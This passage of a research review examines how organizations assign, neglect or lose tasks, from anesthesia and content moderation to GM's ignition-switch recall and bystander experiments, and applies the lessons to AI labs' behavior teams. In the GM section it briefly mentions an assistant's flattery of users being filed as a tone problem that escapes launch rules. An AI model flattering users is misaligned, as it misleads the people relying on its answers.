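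In another study in the review, O'Mahoney and colleagues looked at management consultants whose clients had made them sell through a purchasing department. The consultants avoided the department by describing a new project as an extension of an old one, or by settling the requirements directly with the managers who wanted the work. A team at an AI lab could avoid a release review in the same way. If the lab requires a full behavior review for a new model and a lighter one for an update, a team in a hurry has a reason to call its model an update.

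Human resources staff tried for years to move beyond hiring and employment rules and become partners in business strategy. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Jurisdictional Entrenchment*, Sandholtz, Chung and Waisberg (2019) argue that they failed because a profession's firm hold on its existing tasks helps it keep those tasks but makes it harder to claim new ones.

This is compatible with Huising's finding that health physicists prospered by holding on to everything, because the two groups wanted different things. The health physicists were defending a task they already had, and their rounds gave them knowledge of that task. Human resources staff were claiming a new one, and their reputation for paperwork and rules was little help. A behavior team that grows out of content moderation might have the same difficulty. Its colleagues may trust it completely on what the assistant should refuse but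 never think to ask it how the assistant should teach fractions.

### How a task drifts from its purpose

A function can also keep its task and its authority while the task itself changes. Augustine (2021), in *We're Not Like Those Crazy Hippies*, studied this among university sustainability managers, an occupation created in response to outside pressure. From the late 1990s, students and campaigning organizations in North America pressed universities to take responsibility for sustainability, by which they meant social justice and economic equality as well as the environment. Universities responded by hiring sustainability managers, the first in 2004, and by 2016 the United States and Canada had an estimated 2,000 sustainability professionals in higher education.

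The campaign had given the managers a purpose but no list of tasks. One told Augustine that his job description "was thrown together in about two days". They began calling one another for advice and formed a professional association. From 2006 to 2009 they drew up a common rating system for universities, which in effect defined their work. Several drafts and the comments on them survive. Augustine analyzed 1,347 comments on 122 proposed indicators, interviewed 29 managers and spent 50 hours observing one of them at work.

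The first draft closely matched the campaign's demands. It gave social concerns the same weight as environmental ones and included equal pay, faculty diversity and benefits for same-sex partners. Over the following drafts, the managers removed 63% of the indicators on social responsibility and community engagement, compared with 26% of those on education and research, 19% on campus operations and 17% on governance and finance. Augustine calls this "jurisdictional drift", in which an occupation's tasks move away from its original purpose.

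The managers censored themselves because they wanted to seem neutral, and most of their reasons concerned how they would look to other people. Some feared that trustees and local communities would think they were pushing a political agenda. Others wanted indicators based on statistics, and one reviewer called diversity "a computational swamp". Augustine found no sign that a rival department was competing for the social tasks, and the comments described trouble that people expected but had not met. The managers did care about the cause. They spoke of passion and financial sacrifice, and some attended marches.

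Later the managers discreetly took back a little of what they had given up. When students began demanding that universities sell their fossil fuel investments, many managers agreed with them but felt that investment was outside their job. The manager Augustine observed told her he would take no position. But over the next few months he arranged the money and student support to bring the campaign's best-known speaker to campus, and he sat quietly in the back row at the event. Most of the other discarded tasks attracted no new outside pressure, and the managers left them alone.

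The percentages don't prove that the cuts were mistakes. Some indicators were vague, and a broad rating system that few universities would join might have achieved less than a narrow one. A published standard is also an imperfect record of daily work, as the hidden help with the fossil-fuel campaign shows. The study has stronger evidence for the sequence of events, because Augustine could compare successive drafts instead of relying on people's memories.

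A behavior team could drift in much the same way. Suppose a lab sets one up to make its assistant good for people, after public criticism that the assistant is bad for lonely users. The team's first tests include whether users come to depend on the assistant, whether it encourages them to see friends, and whether its advice serves them a year later. These are all hard to score, and some would look to colleagues like moralizing. Factual accuracy and correct refusals are easy to score, and nobody calls them political. After a few revisions the team might be testing mostly accuracy and refusals, though no one decided to abandon the lonely users. Hiring committed people would not necessarily prevent this, since the sustainability managers were committed too. The kind of person in the job may also change. According to Kellogg Insight's *Grace Augustine*, a page listing her later research with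 Brayden King, activists hold such posts at first, and this changes over time.

The comparison is weaker for a team that executives create on their own initiative with a narrow task, because it has less to drift from. Augustine could measure the drift only because old drafts had survived, many of them in the Internet Archive. For other teams, a lab can make drift easy to check by keeping its first list of intended tests, comparing it with the current list every year, and asking who removed each missing item and why.

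### Contests over AI inside organizations

Fieldwork can't establish how often functions lose their tasks because each study covers so few cases. Huising studied two groups at one university, and Waring and Currie studied one hospital. Broader datasets omit most of what a fieldworker sees. Sako, Qian and Attolini (2022), in *Future of professional work*, used a large database of online job advertisements from 2014 to 2020 to study who takes on digital tasks in legal work. They compared traditional British law firms with firms of a newer legal form, Britain with the United States, and the legal sector with others. Where lawyers guarded their profession more closely, the new tasks tended to stay with lawyers or their legal assistants, and digital skills brought less extra pay. Where they guarded it less closely, employers relied more on people from other fields, such as data scientists. But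 an advertisement only records what an employer wanted, and the person hired may end up doing something else.

Some fieldworkers have studied workplaces as they adopted AI. *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (2025) cites a study in which the people responsible for an AI system and the sales managers whose work it would affect disagreed about what was worth knowing, how to find it out and "who has the authority to make decisions around those issues". Their dispute over authority was therefore partly about evidence. AI labs have the same dispute when user trials favor a new version and experienced testers distrust it, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. Whoever decides which result counts has much of the power to block a release, even without formal authority. The same paper cites Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, who studied the Dutch police after they adopted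 a crime-prediction algorithm and found a new occupational group forming around it. A lab that looks for an owner only among its existing functions may therefore overlook the people who end up doing the work.

Both of these workplaces used AI rather than building it, so they resemble deployers more than labs. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) also reports research done inside a company. Its first author was the company's AI governance officer, a job close to that of a behavior team's leader, and was responsible for the compliance work under study. The officer designed and ran a workshop about that work, then helped carry out the work that followed. The second author, an academic with no connection to the company, met the officer every week and challenged claims that might overstate the workshop's effects.

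The officer heard preparatory conversations with the company's leaders that an outsider would rarely hear and, like the health physicists, stayed involved after giving advice. But the officer had a professional stake in the work succeeding, and the authors acknowledge that weekly meetings could not remove it. Their account is therefore better evidence of how an internal function does its task than of whether the company's AI systems behaved better afterwards. Someone without a stake would have to test the systems before and after the work to find that out.

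## Historical cases of contested and abandoned tasks

A task may take much longer to change hands than the few months or years fieldworkers usually spend watching a workplace. Historians can follow a task for decades, and the records are long enough to do so for helping people with everyday personal problems, giving anesthesia, finding information and moderating what people post online. In each case, a group that might have kept or claimed the task let it go, though the reasons differed.

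### Everyday personal problems

Abbott's last case study in *The System of Professions* begins in 1850 and ends with a section headed "The Clergy Surrender". Around 1850, an American who was grieving, drinking too much or miserable in a marriage could go to a minister for help. Ministers dealt with such problems alongside preaching, baptisms and burials, and understood them mainly as matters of faith and conduct.

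Neurologists made the first rival claim. In 1869 George Beard, a New York neurologist, popularized the term neurasthenia for a supposed exhaustion of the nerves. In *American Nervousness* (1881), he blamed it on modern life, including the telegraph and the newspapers. Tiredness and worry now had a medical name, and neurologists treated them with rest, diet and mild electric currents. Psychiatrists then mostly ran asylums. In the early twentieth century they moved into clinics and private offices, and some began to argue that ordinary prejudice and hatred were also questions of mental hygiene. Around the end of the First World War, they expected army officers, judges and legislators to need psychiatric terms in their own work. Sigmund Freud's theories then gave them a way to connect everyday unhappiness with treatment by talking.

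Some ministers tried to keep the task. In 1906 Elwood Worcester, the rector of Emmanuel Church in Boston, began treating nervous troubles with the help of doctors, but many physicians objected and the movement he started lost momentum within a few years. Ministers later went to psychiatrists to learn. From 1925 Anton Boisen, a minister who had himself been a patient in a mental hospital, trained theology students at a state hospital in Massachusetts.

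The eventual settlement left the clergy with a small role. *Who Can Do Psychotherapy*, a guide to the field, names psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and psychiatric social workers as the chief professionals who handle people in trouble. It lists ministers, along with nurses and teachers, among the "helpers or adjuncts".

The long contest harmed people who needed help, because they got whichever treatment was in favor. The writer Charlotte Perkins Gilman went to the neurologist Silas Weir Mitchell in 1887 for his rest cure. He told her to live a domestic life and give up writing, and she later recalled that three months of obeying him had brought her close to mental ruin. A minister might not have done better. Controlled comparisons of treatments were almost unknown, so neither the ministers nor the neurologists could show that their help worked.

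People were already taking their troubles to ministers when neurologists offered a name for those troubles and a treatment. Similarly, if customer support at an AI lab is the first to hear from lonely users, another team that names the pattern and finds a way to measure it may well end up with the task, whether or not it understands those users better.

### Giving anesthesia

A dentist gave the first public demonstration of ether at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1846. Before then, the hospital operated on 34 patients a year, and five years later the number had tripled (Nursing Clio, 2021). Surgeons came to depend on anesthesia, but few American physicians wanted to give it. *The Role of World War II and the European Theater of Operations* (Waisel, 2001) attributes this partly to ether itself, which was so simple, safe and effective that doctors had little reason to study it. Dentists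 also used ether often, which made giving it seem even less like a doctor's job.

Surgeons therefore gave the work of anesthesia to medical students, newly qualified doctors and nurses. *A Historical Study of Nurse Anesthesia Education in Nebraska* (Hadenfeldt, 2006) found that surgeons were recruiting and training nurses for it by the 1870s. Around the turn of the century, the larger hospitals employed nurse anesthetists because they needed experienced people who would stay in the job, according to the Wood Library-Museum, which collects the history of the specialty. Physicians still thought little of the subject. Sixty years after the ether demonstration, Harvard had money for a chair of anesthesia, but the dean of its medical school wrote that "a good man would not want to tie himself down to that". Harvard spent the money on pharmacology until 1941.

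Some doctors were already unhappy with this. *Anæsthesia in American Hospitals* (1912), an unsigned British commentary, called the average American standard "deplorably low" and complained that hospitals thought any new resident or even an undergraduate fit to give an anesthetic. That same year, American physicians who specialized in anesthesia formed a national association (McGoldrick, 2015, *The History of Professionalism in Anesthesiology*). But by then many nurses had far more practice at giving anesthetics than most doctors.

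Physicians sought to legally bar nurses from giving anesthetics. In 1916 the Kentucky State Board of Health resolved that only physicians could give them, except in an emergency, according to Vital Times (2020). The surgeon Louis Frank challenged the rule with Margaret Hatfield, a nurse he employed who had given anesthetics to more than 1,200 patients. A lower court agreed with the board, but Kentucky's highest court reversed the decision over its chief justice's dissent.

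In the majority opinion in *Frank v. South*, Hurt (1917) reasoned that practicing medicine meant diagnosing an ailment, deciding on a remedy and prescribing it. In his view, Frank did all of this, and Hatfield only carried out his instructions. The board's side objected that she would have to use her own judgment if, for example, a patient's symptoms called for a different anesthetic. Hurt replied that any nurse with orders to give a medicine when the pulse quickens must also use judgment, and that if this counted as practicing medicine, the sick could pay only licensed physicians to look after them.

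Witnesses disagreed about whether doctors or nurses were better at giving anesthesia, and the court left that question to the medical profession and the legislature. The record did not show that Kentucky specially tested either group on anesthesia before licensing them. A doctor who had never given ether could therefore do so legally, while Hatfield, a nurse, needed a court ruling.

Doctors in Los Angeles tried again in 1934, suing Dagmar Nelson, a nurse anesthetist at a hospital there. California's Supreme Court rejected their claim in May 1936. In *Chalmers-Francis v. Nelson*, Chief Justice Waste (1936) relied on testimony that nurses everywhere gave anesthetics under the surgeon's immediate supervision. He added that the surgeon had the power, "and therefore the duty", to direct the nurse during the operation.

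Both rulings put the nurse under the surgeon's authority, which Abbott called subordination, but did not describe how the two should work together. In *Legal requirements of physician supervision* (1984), the nurse anesthetists' association (AANA) pointed out that the California ruling required only that the surgeon have the power to direct the nurse. He could stay silent throughout the operation. The surgeon might therefore be responsible for an anesthetic he knew less about than the nurse who gave it. The same can happen when an executive approves a model that other people trained and tested.

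Physicians had more success by developing their own knowledge. In 1927 Ralph Waters set up an anesthesia department at the University of Wisconsin with a demanding three-year training program. At least 27 of its graduates later led departments elsewhere, McGoldrick reports, and in 1940 the specialty gained an independent certifying board. Its prestige grew more slowly. When one young doctor gave up internal medicine for anesthesia, his friends and family asked whether he would still be a real doctor.

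The Second World War helped to change this. Waisel notes that the military needed anesthetists, but most civilian anesthetists were nurses and most of the nurses were women, whom it could not easily draft, so it trained doctors instead. Some took twelve-week courses, and in 1942 and 1943 the US Army sent 99 medical officers to British hospitals, where they saw respected physicians giving anesthesia. At home, wage controls led employers to offer health insurance in place of higher pay. Insured patients had more operations, and after the war hospitals had many well-paid posts for anesthesiologists.

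A study of university hospitals found that physicians and residents gave 18% of anesthetics in 1940 and 75% in 1962. Doctors had lost in both courts but still gained most of the work, at least at these hospitals. Nurses remained in the field, as membership of their association grew by 400% between 1940 and 1960. Waisel believes the specialty could not have reached its present state without the growth of insurance, but he considers it impossible to say how it would have developed without the war.

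Patients faced the risk in the meantime, and nobody knows how large it was. According to a history from Wayne State University, few patients died in the early years because operations were short and limited. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd published one of the first American studies of anesthesia deaths across several hospitals in 1954, more than a century after Americans began using ether in surgery. The study covered 599,548 anesthetics at ten institutions.

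### Searching for information

Before the web, someone who needed an obscure fact could ask a reference librarian. Librarians knew the indexes and catalogues, and good ones began by asking what the person actually needed. More than 70 search engines appeared between 1989 and 2011, and people could search for themselves at home.

In a 2014 paper in the *Academy of Management Journal*, Andrew Nelson, who studies management at the University of Oregon, and Jennifer Irwin, a business professor and former librarian, traced how American librarians reacted to internet search. They analyzed 199 articles that librarians had written for one another over 22 years, according to the University of Oregon's *Internet search engines drove U.S. librarians to redefine themselves*. Early articles described search as a niche technology and stressed that librarians did the job better. Nelson summed up the attitude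 as a belief that search "wasn't going to spread and be widely used".

Nelson and Irwin called the result a "paradox of expertise". According to Infostory's *How Librarians Reacted and Adapted to Google* (2013), librarians knew a great deal about finding information but failed to extend that skill as the new technology emerged. They could probably see more clearly than anyone how crude the first search engines were, which made it easy to conclude that the public would see it too.

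Software companies claimed the task. According to the review of Abbott's book, Google "seized vast swathes" of what had been librarians' territory. Librarians had thought of themselves as the person with the best answer, but then came to describe themselves as interpreters and connectors who point people to useful material, according to the University of Oregon's *Researcher*. Nobody negotiated the resulting settlement, in which librarians kept an advisory role and the public did most of its own searching.

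Librarians lost standing. The public's loss is harder to see, because people who searched alone didn't know what a librarian would have asked them. Nelson and Irwin studied what librarians wrote, so they could not measure this loss. Their study also doesn't establish that librarians would have kept control of search if they had welcomed internet search earlier, since the search companies had far more money and computers.

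Doctors could show the same contempt for a crude AI assistant and leave its health answers without a qualified owner. Those who try the assistant and find its advice poor may assume that patients will not rely on it. If they then decline to help improve it, the product team will decide what good health advice looks like.

### Moderating what people post

Online services have always needed people to remove abuse, but for years they hardly treated this as a job. Catherine Buni and Soraya Chemaly reported in Type Investigations (2016) that AOL, an early internet provider, gave volunteers free subscriptions in exchange for watching its chat rooms. The law put little pressure on companies to do more, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protected them from liability for most of what their users posted.

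Volunteers and improvisation could not keep up as the big platforms grew. By mid-2006 people were watching more than 100 million YouTube videos a day. A team of ten worked in shifts around the clock to review videos that users had flagged as offensive. Julie Mora-Blanco, who had studied art, joined that summer at 25 and received instructions that fit on a single folded sheet of paper. When the sheet didn't help, the team asked themselves whether they could share the video with their families. Facebook's moderators worked in much the same way in 2008, removing whatever made them feel bad in their stomachs.

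The more powerful people in these companies did not regard the problem as theirs. Many early internet firms thought of themselves as software companies, according to Techdirt's *Why The History Of Content Moderation Matters*. Feerst writes in *Your Speech, Their Rules* that the platforms had set out to get rid of gatekeepers and never meant to become them. Joi Podgorny, a former vice president of a moderation contractor, told Buni and Chemaly that founders and developers resisted even trying to understand the work. Companies treated moderation as customer service, paid little for it and often hired women to do it. In *Custodians of the Internet*, a member of YouTube's policy team told Gillespie that in an ideal world moderators would just "turn the lights on and off and sweep the floors", but added that there were always gray cases. The role the employee described is dirty work in Hughes's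 sense.

The people who already moderated content, together with a few lawyers, turned moderation into a formal function. In 2009 Dave Willner wrote the first draft of Facebook's rules, which was about 15,000 words long. That November the company formed a moderation team of about twelve and hired a lawyer, Jud Hoffman, for a new leading post. They had to replace gut feeling with rules about what a moderator could see on the screen, because people in different places judged the same content differently. When users flagged a YouTube video of two boys fighting, moderators in India saw adults and left it up, while Mora-Blanco in California saw children. As with library cataloguing, written rules also made it easier to hand much of the work to cheaper staff, including contractors in places such as Manila.

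How much these teams could accomplish depended on whether engineers would help them. In June 2009 somebody uploaded a video of Neda Agha-Soltan, a young woman, dying from a gunshot wound at a protest in Iran. It broke YouTube's rule against graphic violence, but the moderators thought it too important to remove. In less than a day, they worked out an exception for newsworthy material with the legal department, and an engineer built a warning screen. Mora-Blanco later spent five years at Twitter, where colleagues respected the trust and safety team and its members had plenty of ideas. But Twitter had no engineer dedicated to harassment until 2014, so the team had few means of making the product changes it wanted.

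Trust and safety gradually became a recognized occupation, with a professional association in 2020 and a journal in 2021. Governments also began to legislate, with different aims. The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that opposes such laws, contrasts New York's law and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which target hate speech or misinformation, with laws in Texas and Florida that try to make companies host certain political speakers. Companies can also change how they moderate. *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* (Rogers, de Keulenaar and colleagues, 2025) describes an apparent shift at X, formerly Twitter, away from rulings on posts and toward Community Notes, which users write and rate.

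Users and moderators were harmed while companies hesitated. One writer, whom Buni and Chemaly call Erica Munnings, published a feminist article and faced a coordinated attack across several platforms. She could not remove the attackers' one-star reviews from her business page, and nobody answered her reports of abuse. She lost business and income as a result. Mora-Blanco's team at YouTube had anxiety, drank heavily and had trouble sleeping. When they described the images to a therapist, the therapist was frightened.

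### Status, visible harm and outside pressure

| Task | Did it look low in status? | Who could see the harm? | Did an outside body force a settlement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal problems | Not clearly; it was one part of a minister's wider duties | Mostly the sufferers and their families | No |
| Anesthesia | Yes, to American physicians | Surgeons saw individual deaths, but large studies came late | In part; courts protected nurses' right to do it |
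| Internet search | No; librarians valued it and looked down on the new tool | Hardly anyone | No |
| Content moderation | Yes | Moderators and targets, but few executives | Late, and with conflicting aims |

Low status helps explain why physicians left anesthesia to others and why platforms gave moderation so few resources. It doesn't explain the case of search. Librarians regarded search as one of their central skills, and they underestimated the newcomers because they thought so highly of the task. A lab that looks for neglected behavior only among tedious jobs may therefore overlook work that its experts consider too serious to leave to a product team.

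The same work can also have different status in different places. British physicians gave anesthetics from the start, and their colleagues respected them for it. Waisel attributes this partly to precedent and partly to chloroform, which was more complicated to give than ether. If he is right, ether's ease of use made the work more likely to be neglected. An assistant's everyday advice may be neglected for a similar reason, because if its answers about a medicine are usually adequate, specialists have little reason to study the ones that aren't.

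Harm seems to have prompted action when it reached someone who could assign staff. Surgeons stood next to the patient and were answerable for the operation, so they had good reason to hire experienced nurses. Content moderators could hide the need for their work by doing it well. One moderator's task was to remove the worst material before her colleagues and supervisors could see it. Brian Pontarelli, who ran a moderation software company, told Buni and Chemaly that many firms did little until inaction cost them money. In 2015 Twitter's chief executive, Dick Costolo, wrote in an internal memo that the company was losing "core user after core user" by failing to deal with trolling.

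Outside bodies rarely decided who would own a task. The courts in Kentucky and California ruled on whether nurses were breaking the law by giving anesthetics, but did not decide whether nurses or physicians gave them better. Wartime training and health insurance did more to move the work to physicians, although neither was mainly intended to do so. Governments sometimes forced platforms to decide about particular posts. In 2006, Thailand threatened to block YouTube over twenty videos, and Nicole Wong, the lawyer in charge of YouTube's content policy, agreed with her colleagues to hide most of them from viewers in Thailand. YouTube still had to decide for itself who would handle the next dispute and with what staff.

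These comparisons can suggest explanations but can't test them, because four cases are too few to separate the effect of status from the effects of visibility and outside pressure. The tasks also differ in period, technology and law.

### Tasks that left no record

All four tasks eventually had a recognized owner, but they are known largely because somebody claimed them, so they don't show that neglected work usually finds an owner. Once anesthesiologists had departments and journals, they wrote the history of their specialty, and nurse anesthetists wrote their own. Court files on Hatfield and Nelson exist because doctors and nurses both wanted the work. Nelson and Irwin could study librarians because librarians discussed search in their own journals.

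A task that nobody ever claims has no association, journal or lawsuit, and historians usually don't write about it. It might be a check that every department assumed another was making, or a kind of complaint that staff never learned to recognize. A collection of successful claims can't show whether such tasks are rare or very common. The surviving histories are also biased, because the groups that won the work wrote many of them and had reason to describe the period before their arrival as primitive.

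Researchers can avoid part of this problem by starting from a harm and working backward to the people who might have prevented it, as investigators did with the faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars. They can then find tasks that no occupation ever wanted, but only if the harm was serious enough for someone to investigate.

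## Investigations and experiments on tasks that were shared but not owned

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) told the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that it would recall small cars whose ignition switches turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key from "run" to "accessory" on the highway. This would shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM had sold cars with this switch since 2002. It eventually acknowledged 15 deaths, while Automotive Fleet put the number tied to the switches at 124.

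GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who chaired the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) states that his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents.

### How stalling became a matter of convenience

The switch itself had an owner, a GM engineer who set its specification and dealt with the supplier. The specification called for at least 15 newton-centimeters of turning force, but early versions fell short, one of them at 9.5, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014). A stiffer switch might have had electrical faults and delayed production. The engineer wrote that he was tired of "the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on.

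Drivers complained almost as soon as GM sold the first cars, and its engineers knew that the cars were stalling. In 2004 the engineers classed the stalls as a "customer convenience" problem, according to Weinstein and Wild's *The General Motors Cobalt ignition failure case study*, which takes its facts from the opening pages of Valukas's report. That label meant a fix had to be worth its price, whereas cost would have been irrelevant if they had classed the stalls as a safety defect.

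GM opened an engineering inquiry in November 2004, and its proposals went to two committees that considered changes to cars in production. One committee included engineers from many parts of the vehicle, whose job was to notice when a fault in one system affected another. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a presentation to that committee on March 1, 2005, which listed two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM closed the inquiry that month without action. According to a statement of facts that GM later admitted in an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, it did so because no fix represented "an acceptable business case".

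The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance objected. He thought that suddenly losing power steering and brakes was dangerous enough to justify a fix at any cost, but he lost the argument. GM had closed another report about the key, from October 2004, on the grounds that the part "met requirements", according to a company chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014). The switch was in fact well below GM's specification, but its engineer had approved it alone and the people investigating the stalls didn't know.

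Valukas attributed the label to ignorance. The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realize that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags, and he believed this led to the debates about cost. Ignorance is probably only part of the explanation. The manager who objected wasn't thinking of the airbags either, but he still saw a danger. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for a separate steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect by itself, but it did not recall cars for the switch for almost four more years. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused Valukas of omitting material showing that GM's top managers did consider stalling a safety defect.

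GM also had reasons to prefer the milder label. In May 2004 its staff gave NHTSA officials a demonstration meant to show that a stalling car was not a safety problem. A notice that GM sent to dealers in February 2005 mentioned stalls, but a senior manager kept the word out of the formal bulletin that replaced it, to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. As a result, a dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. The bulletin offered customers an insert that made the key harder to turn by accident, but only about 430 customers had received one by 2014.

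A label can have the same effect in an AI lab. If staff classify an assistant's flattery as a tone problem, a launch rule written for safety faults won't apply to it. GM's experience also suggests that a label can outlast the reasoning behind it. Between 2004 and 2006 several committees discussed the switch and none reclassified it, perhaps because each had received it as a convenience problem and looked for a solution on those terms. A lab could give one person the job of reopening old classifications when new facts emerge, such as a doctor's report that a "tone" complaint involved a patient who stopped taking a medicine.

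### Ten years of committees

The power to order a recall belonged to a committee of three GM vice presidents. A problem reached them in four steps.

1. The product investigations group studied the fault in cars already on the road.
2. Three officials, one of them a lawyer, decided at a weekly meeting whether it might be a safety defect.
3. One team gathered the information needed for a recall, and a separate committee made a preliminary decision.
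4. The vice presidents decided, usually about a week later.

In the summer of 2005, the people at the weekly meeting decided that the switch was not a safety concern. GM had a clear owner for the decision to recall, but because of that judgment the case never reached them.

In April 2006 GM's engineer for the switch approved a stronger version for new cars but kept the old part number. Investigators then spent years wondering why later cars had fewer of these failures. The health physicists at Eastern also corrected faults without recording them, but they knew what they had done, whereas GM's engineer told investigators in 2012 that he had made no relevant change.

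People outside GM found the cause much sooner. After a crash in Wisconsin killed two teenagers in October 2006, a state trooper examined the wreck and linked the key's position to the airbags' failure. Researchers at Indiana University made the same connection in 2007. GM had an electronic copy of the trooper's report on file that year, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

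GM's lawyers arranged a meeting about the airbags in July 2011, and the product investigations group assigned an investigator. By the following March he had made little progress. Engineers then visited a salvage yard, noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned, and sent a colleague to a bait shop for scales for weighing fish, to measure the force needed to turn it. The next day one of them told his boss that the ignition switch was a probable cause. In May 2012 a GM lawyer asked a vice president to become the "Executive Champion" of the investigation and move it forward.

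Several executives served as the champion through 2013, while the investigators met at long intervals to look for an affordable remedy and a complete explanation. The switch entered the formal recall process on November 5, 2013, after about 804 days of formal investigation. Two days later, GM told NHTSA that it took 13 days on average to reach a decision from that point, but it did not reach one on the switch until January 31, 2014. Naming a senior person therefore did little good here, at least when the role consisted of overseeing meetings and nobody enforced a deadline.

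Valukas wrote that the switch had "passed through an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not identify the actual decision-makers (quoted in NAFUSA, *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014). He continued, "No single person owned any decision", and added that the committees rarely kept minutes (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2014). One witness described what employees called the GM salute, crossing both arms and pointing outward at other people (reproduced in GM Authority, 2014). GM dismissed 15 employees after the report.

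Hindsight can make the danger in 2004 seem more obvious than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an episode had ended thought the ending was more predictable than people who didn't know it did. Valukas knew the outcome before he began, so he could pick out the important complaint from everything customers disliked about a new car. He was also working for the company he was investigating, though prosecutors later obtained admissions that matched much of his account.

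The number of committees also doesn't fully explain the delay. GM reported that in 2012 it took an average of 84 days to go from identifying a problem to carrying out a recall, through the same sequence of committees. GM presented this figure to reassure its regulator, so it may be too low. But if it is roughly right, the mistaken label and the concealed part change probably delayed this recall more than the committees did.

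### Test results that arrive after the patient has left

Hospitals provide better figures on how often shared tasks go wrong than disaster investigations do, because hospitals discharge so many patients and investigations leave out failures that didn't end in disaster. Patients often go home before the laboratory has finished a test that a hospital doctor ordered. That doctor may be off duty when the result arrives, and the patient's regular doctor may not know about the test.

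*Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* describes a child who told staff one night that it hurt to urinate. The doctor on duty ordered a urine culture, but the team that discharged the child didn't know about it. The culture grew bacteria, and nobody followed up on the result. Several days later the child came back with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to the infection, and needed intensive care before recovering.

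Christopher Roy and colleagues measured the problem in *Patient Safety Concerns Arising from Test Results That Return after Hospital Discharge* (2005). They followed 2,644 consecutive patients discharged from two academic hospitals, of whom 1,095 (41%) had test results that came back after they left. Reviewers judged that 191 of the 2,033 late results (about 9%) might require action. The researchers asked the patients' doctors about some of those 191 and received answers about 105. The doctors had been unaware of 65 of the 105 (62%). They agreed that 24 of those 65 required action and that eight were urgent.

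Later work found similar gaps elsewhere. *Critical Test Result Recall Supporting System (CTR RSS) Improves Follow-Up among Patients* cites reviews in which hospitals failed to follow up results for 20% to 62% of inpatients. At one hospital in Sydney, tests ordered on the day of discharge made up 47% of the missed results. At the hospital that treated the child with sepsis, staff took an average of anywhere from 0.4 to 44 days to mark a result as dealt with, depending on the department.

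Unlike GM's engineers, everyone involved here agreed on the kind of problem they had. They would all have called an infected urine sample a medical matter, but it was unclear who should deal with it. *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, a review of studies outside hospitals, found that clinicians, other staff and patients had different ideas about who was responsible for following up. Clinicians often took the task on when a patient worried them, and some kept paper lists or set themselves reminders. These habits probably prevent many failures, but they are lost when the clinician leaves.

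Anuj Dalal, Roy and colleagues tested one remedy, telling particular doctors about late results, in a randomized trial of 441 patients published in 2014. Their software emailed the results to the hospital doctor responsible for the patient and to the patient's primary care doctor. In surveys, 76% of responses from hospital doctors who received the emails showed awareness of the results, compared with 38% from those who didn't. For primary care doctors, the figures were 57% and 33%.

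Knowing about a result did not guarantee that anyone acted on it. In a second randomized trial, published in 2018, Dalal and colleagues checked patients' records for evidence that somebody had acted on results that needed action. They found it for about 61% of patients whose doctors received automatic notifications and 56% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The notified doctors did act sooner, after a median of nine days instead of 14.

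Sending a test result to more people may even make it less likely that anyone acts on it. Hardeep Singh and colleagues (2009) studied 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans of outpatients in the US veterans' health system. When an alert went to two clinicians instead of one, the odds that nobody followed it up in time were about twice as high. Each may have assumed that the other would act. But the study was not randomized, and patients with two clinicians may have had more complicated care to begin with. A call from the radiologist was associated with much lower odds of a missed follow-up.

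For an AI lab, launching a model is like discharging a patient. Complaints and results from long-running user studies may arrive after the people who trained the model have moved to the next one. Posting a late finding in a channel that three teams read is like sending an alert to several clinicians. Sending it to one named researcher would probably ensure she knows about it, but she may still have no slot in the training schedule to fix it. Hospitals also have an advantage over labs because a doctor who sees a dangerous result has a recognized professional duty to the patient.

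### Bystanders and diffusion of responsibility

In psychology, diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when other people could act instead. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Each participant sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students but were recordings. One of these students then seemed to have a seizure and asked for help. The experimenters varied how many other people the participant believed were listening, and measured how long the participant took to leave the room and report the emergency.

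| Other bystanders the participant believed were present | Reported before the seizure ended | Reported within six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 100% |
| One | 62% | 85% |
| Four | 31% | 62% |

Those who failed to report it did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

The table gives the chance that one particular person will help, but a victim needs only one helper among everyone present. If five real bystanders had each had a 31% chance of reporting the seizure in time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one did so would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. With two bystanders at 62% each, it would have been about 86%. A lone bystander's chance was 85%, so on this calculation extra bystanders barely changed the victim's chance of getting help.

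Later research confirmed that individuals are less likely to help when others are present, but found limits to the effect. In a review of the first decade of experiments, Latané and Steve Nida (1981) reported that about 75% of people helped when alone and 53% when others were present. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined studies of more than 7,700 participants and found a moderate average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, possibly because people recognize them faster. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public disputes in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and intervention was more likely when more people were present.

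Maria Plötner and colleagues (2015) found that five-year-olds helped an adult less often when other children were also free to help. This effect disappeared when a barrier kept the other children from helping. The five-year-olds were apparently responding to whether somebody else could take responsibility for helping, rather than to the mere presence of others.

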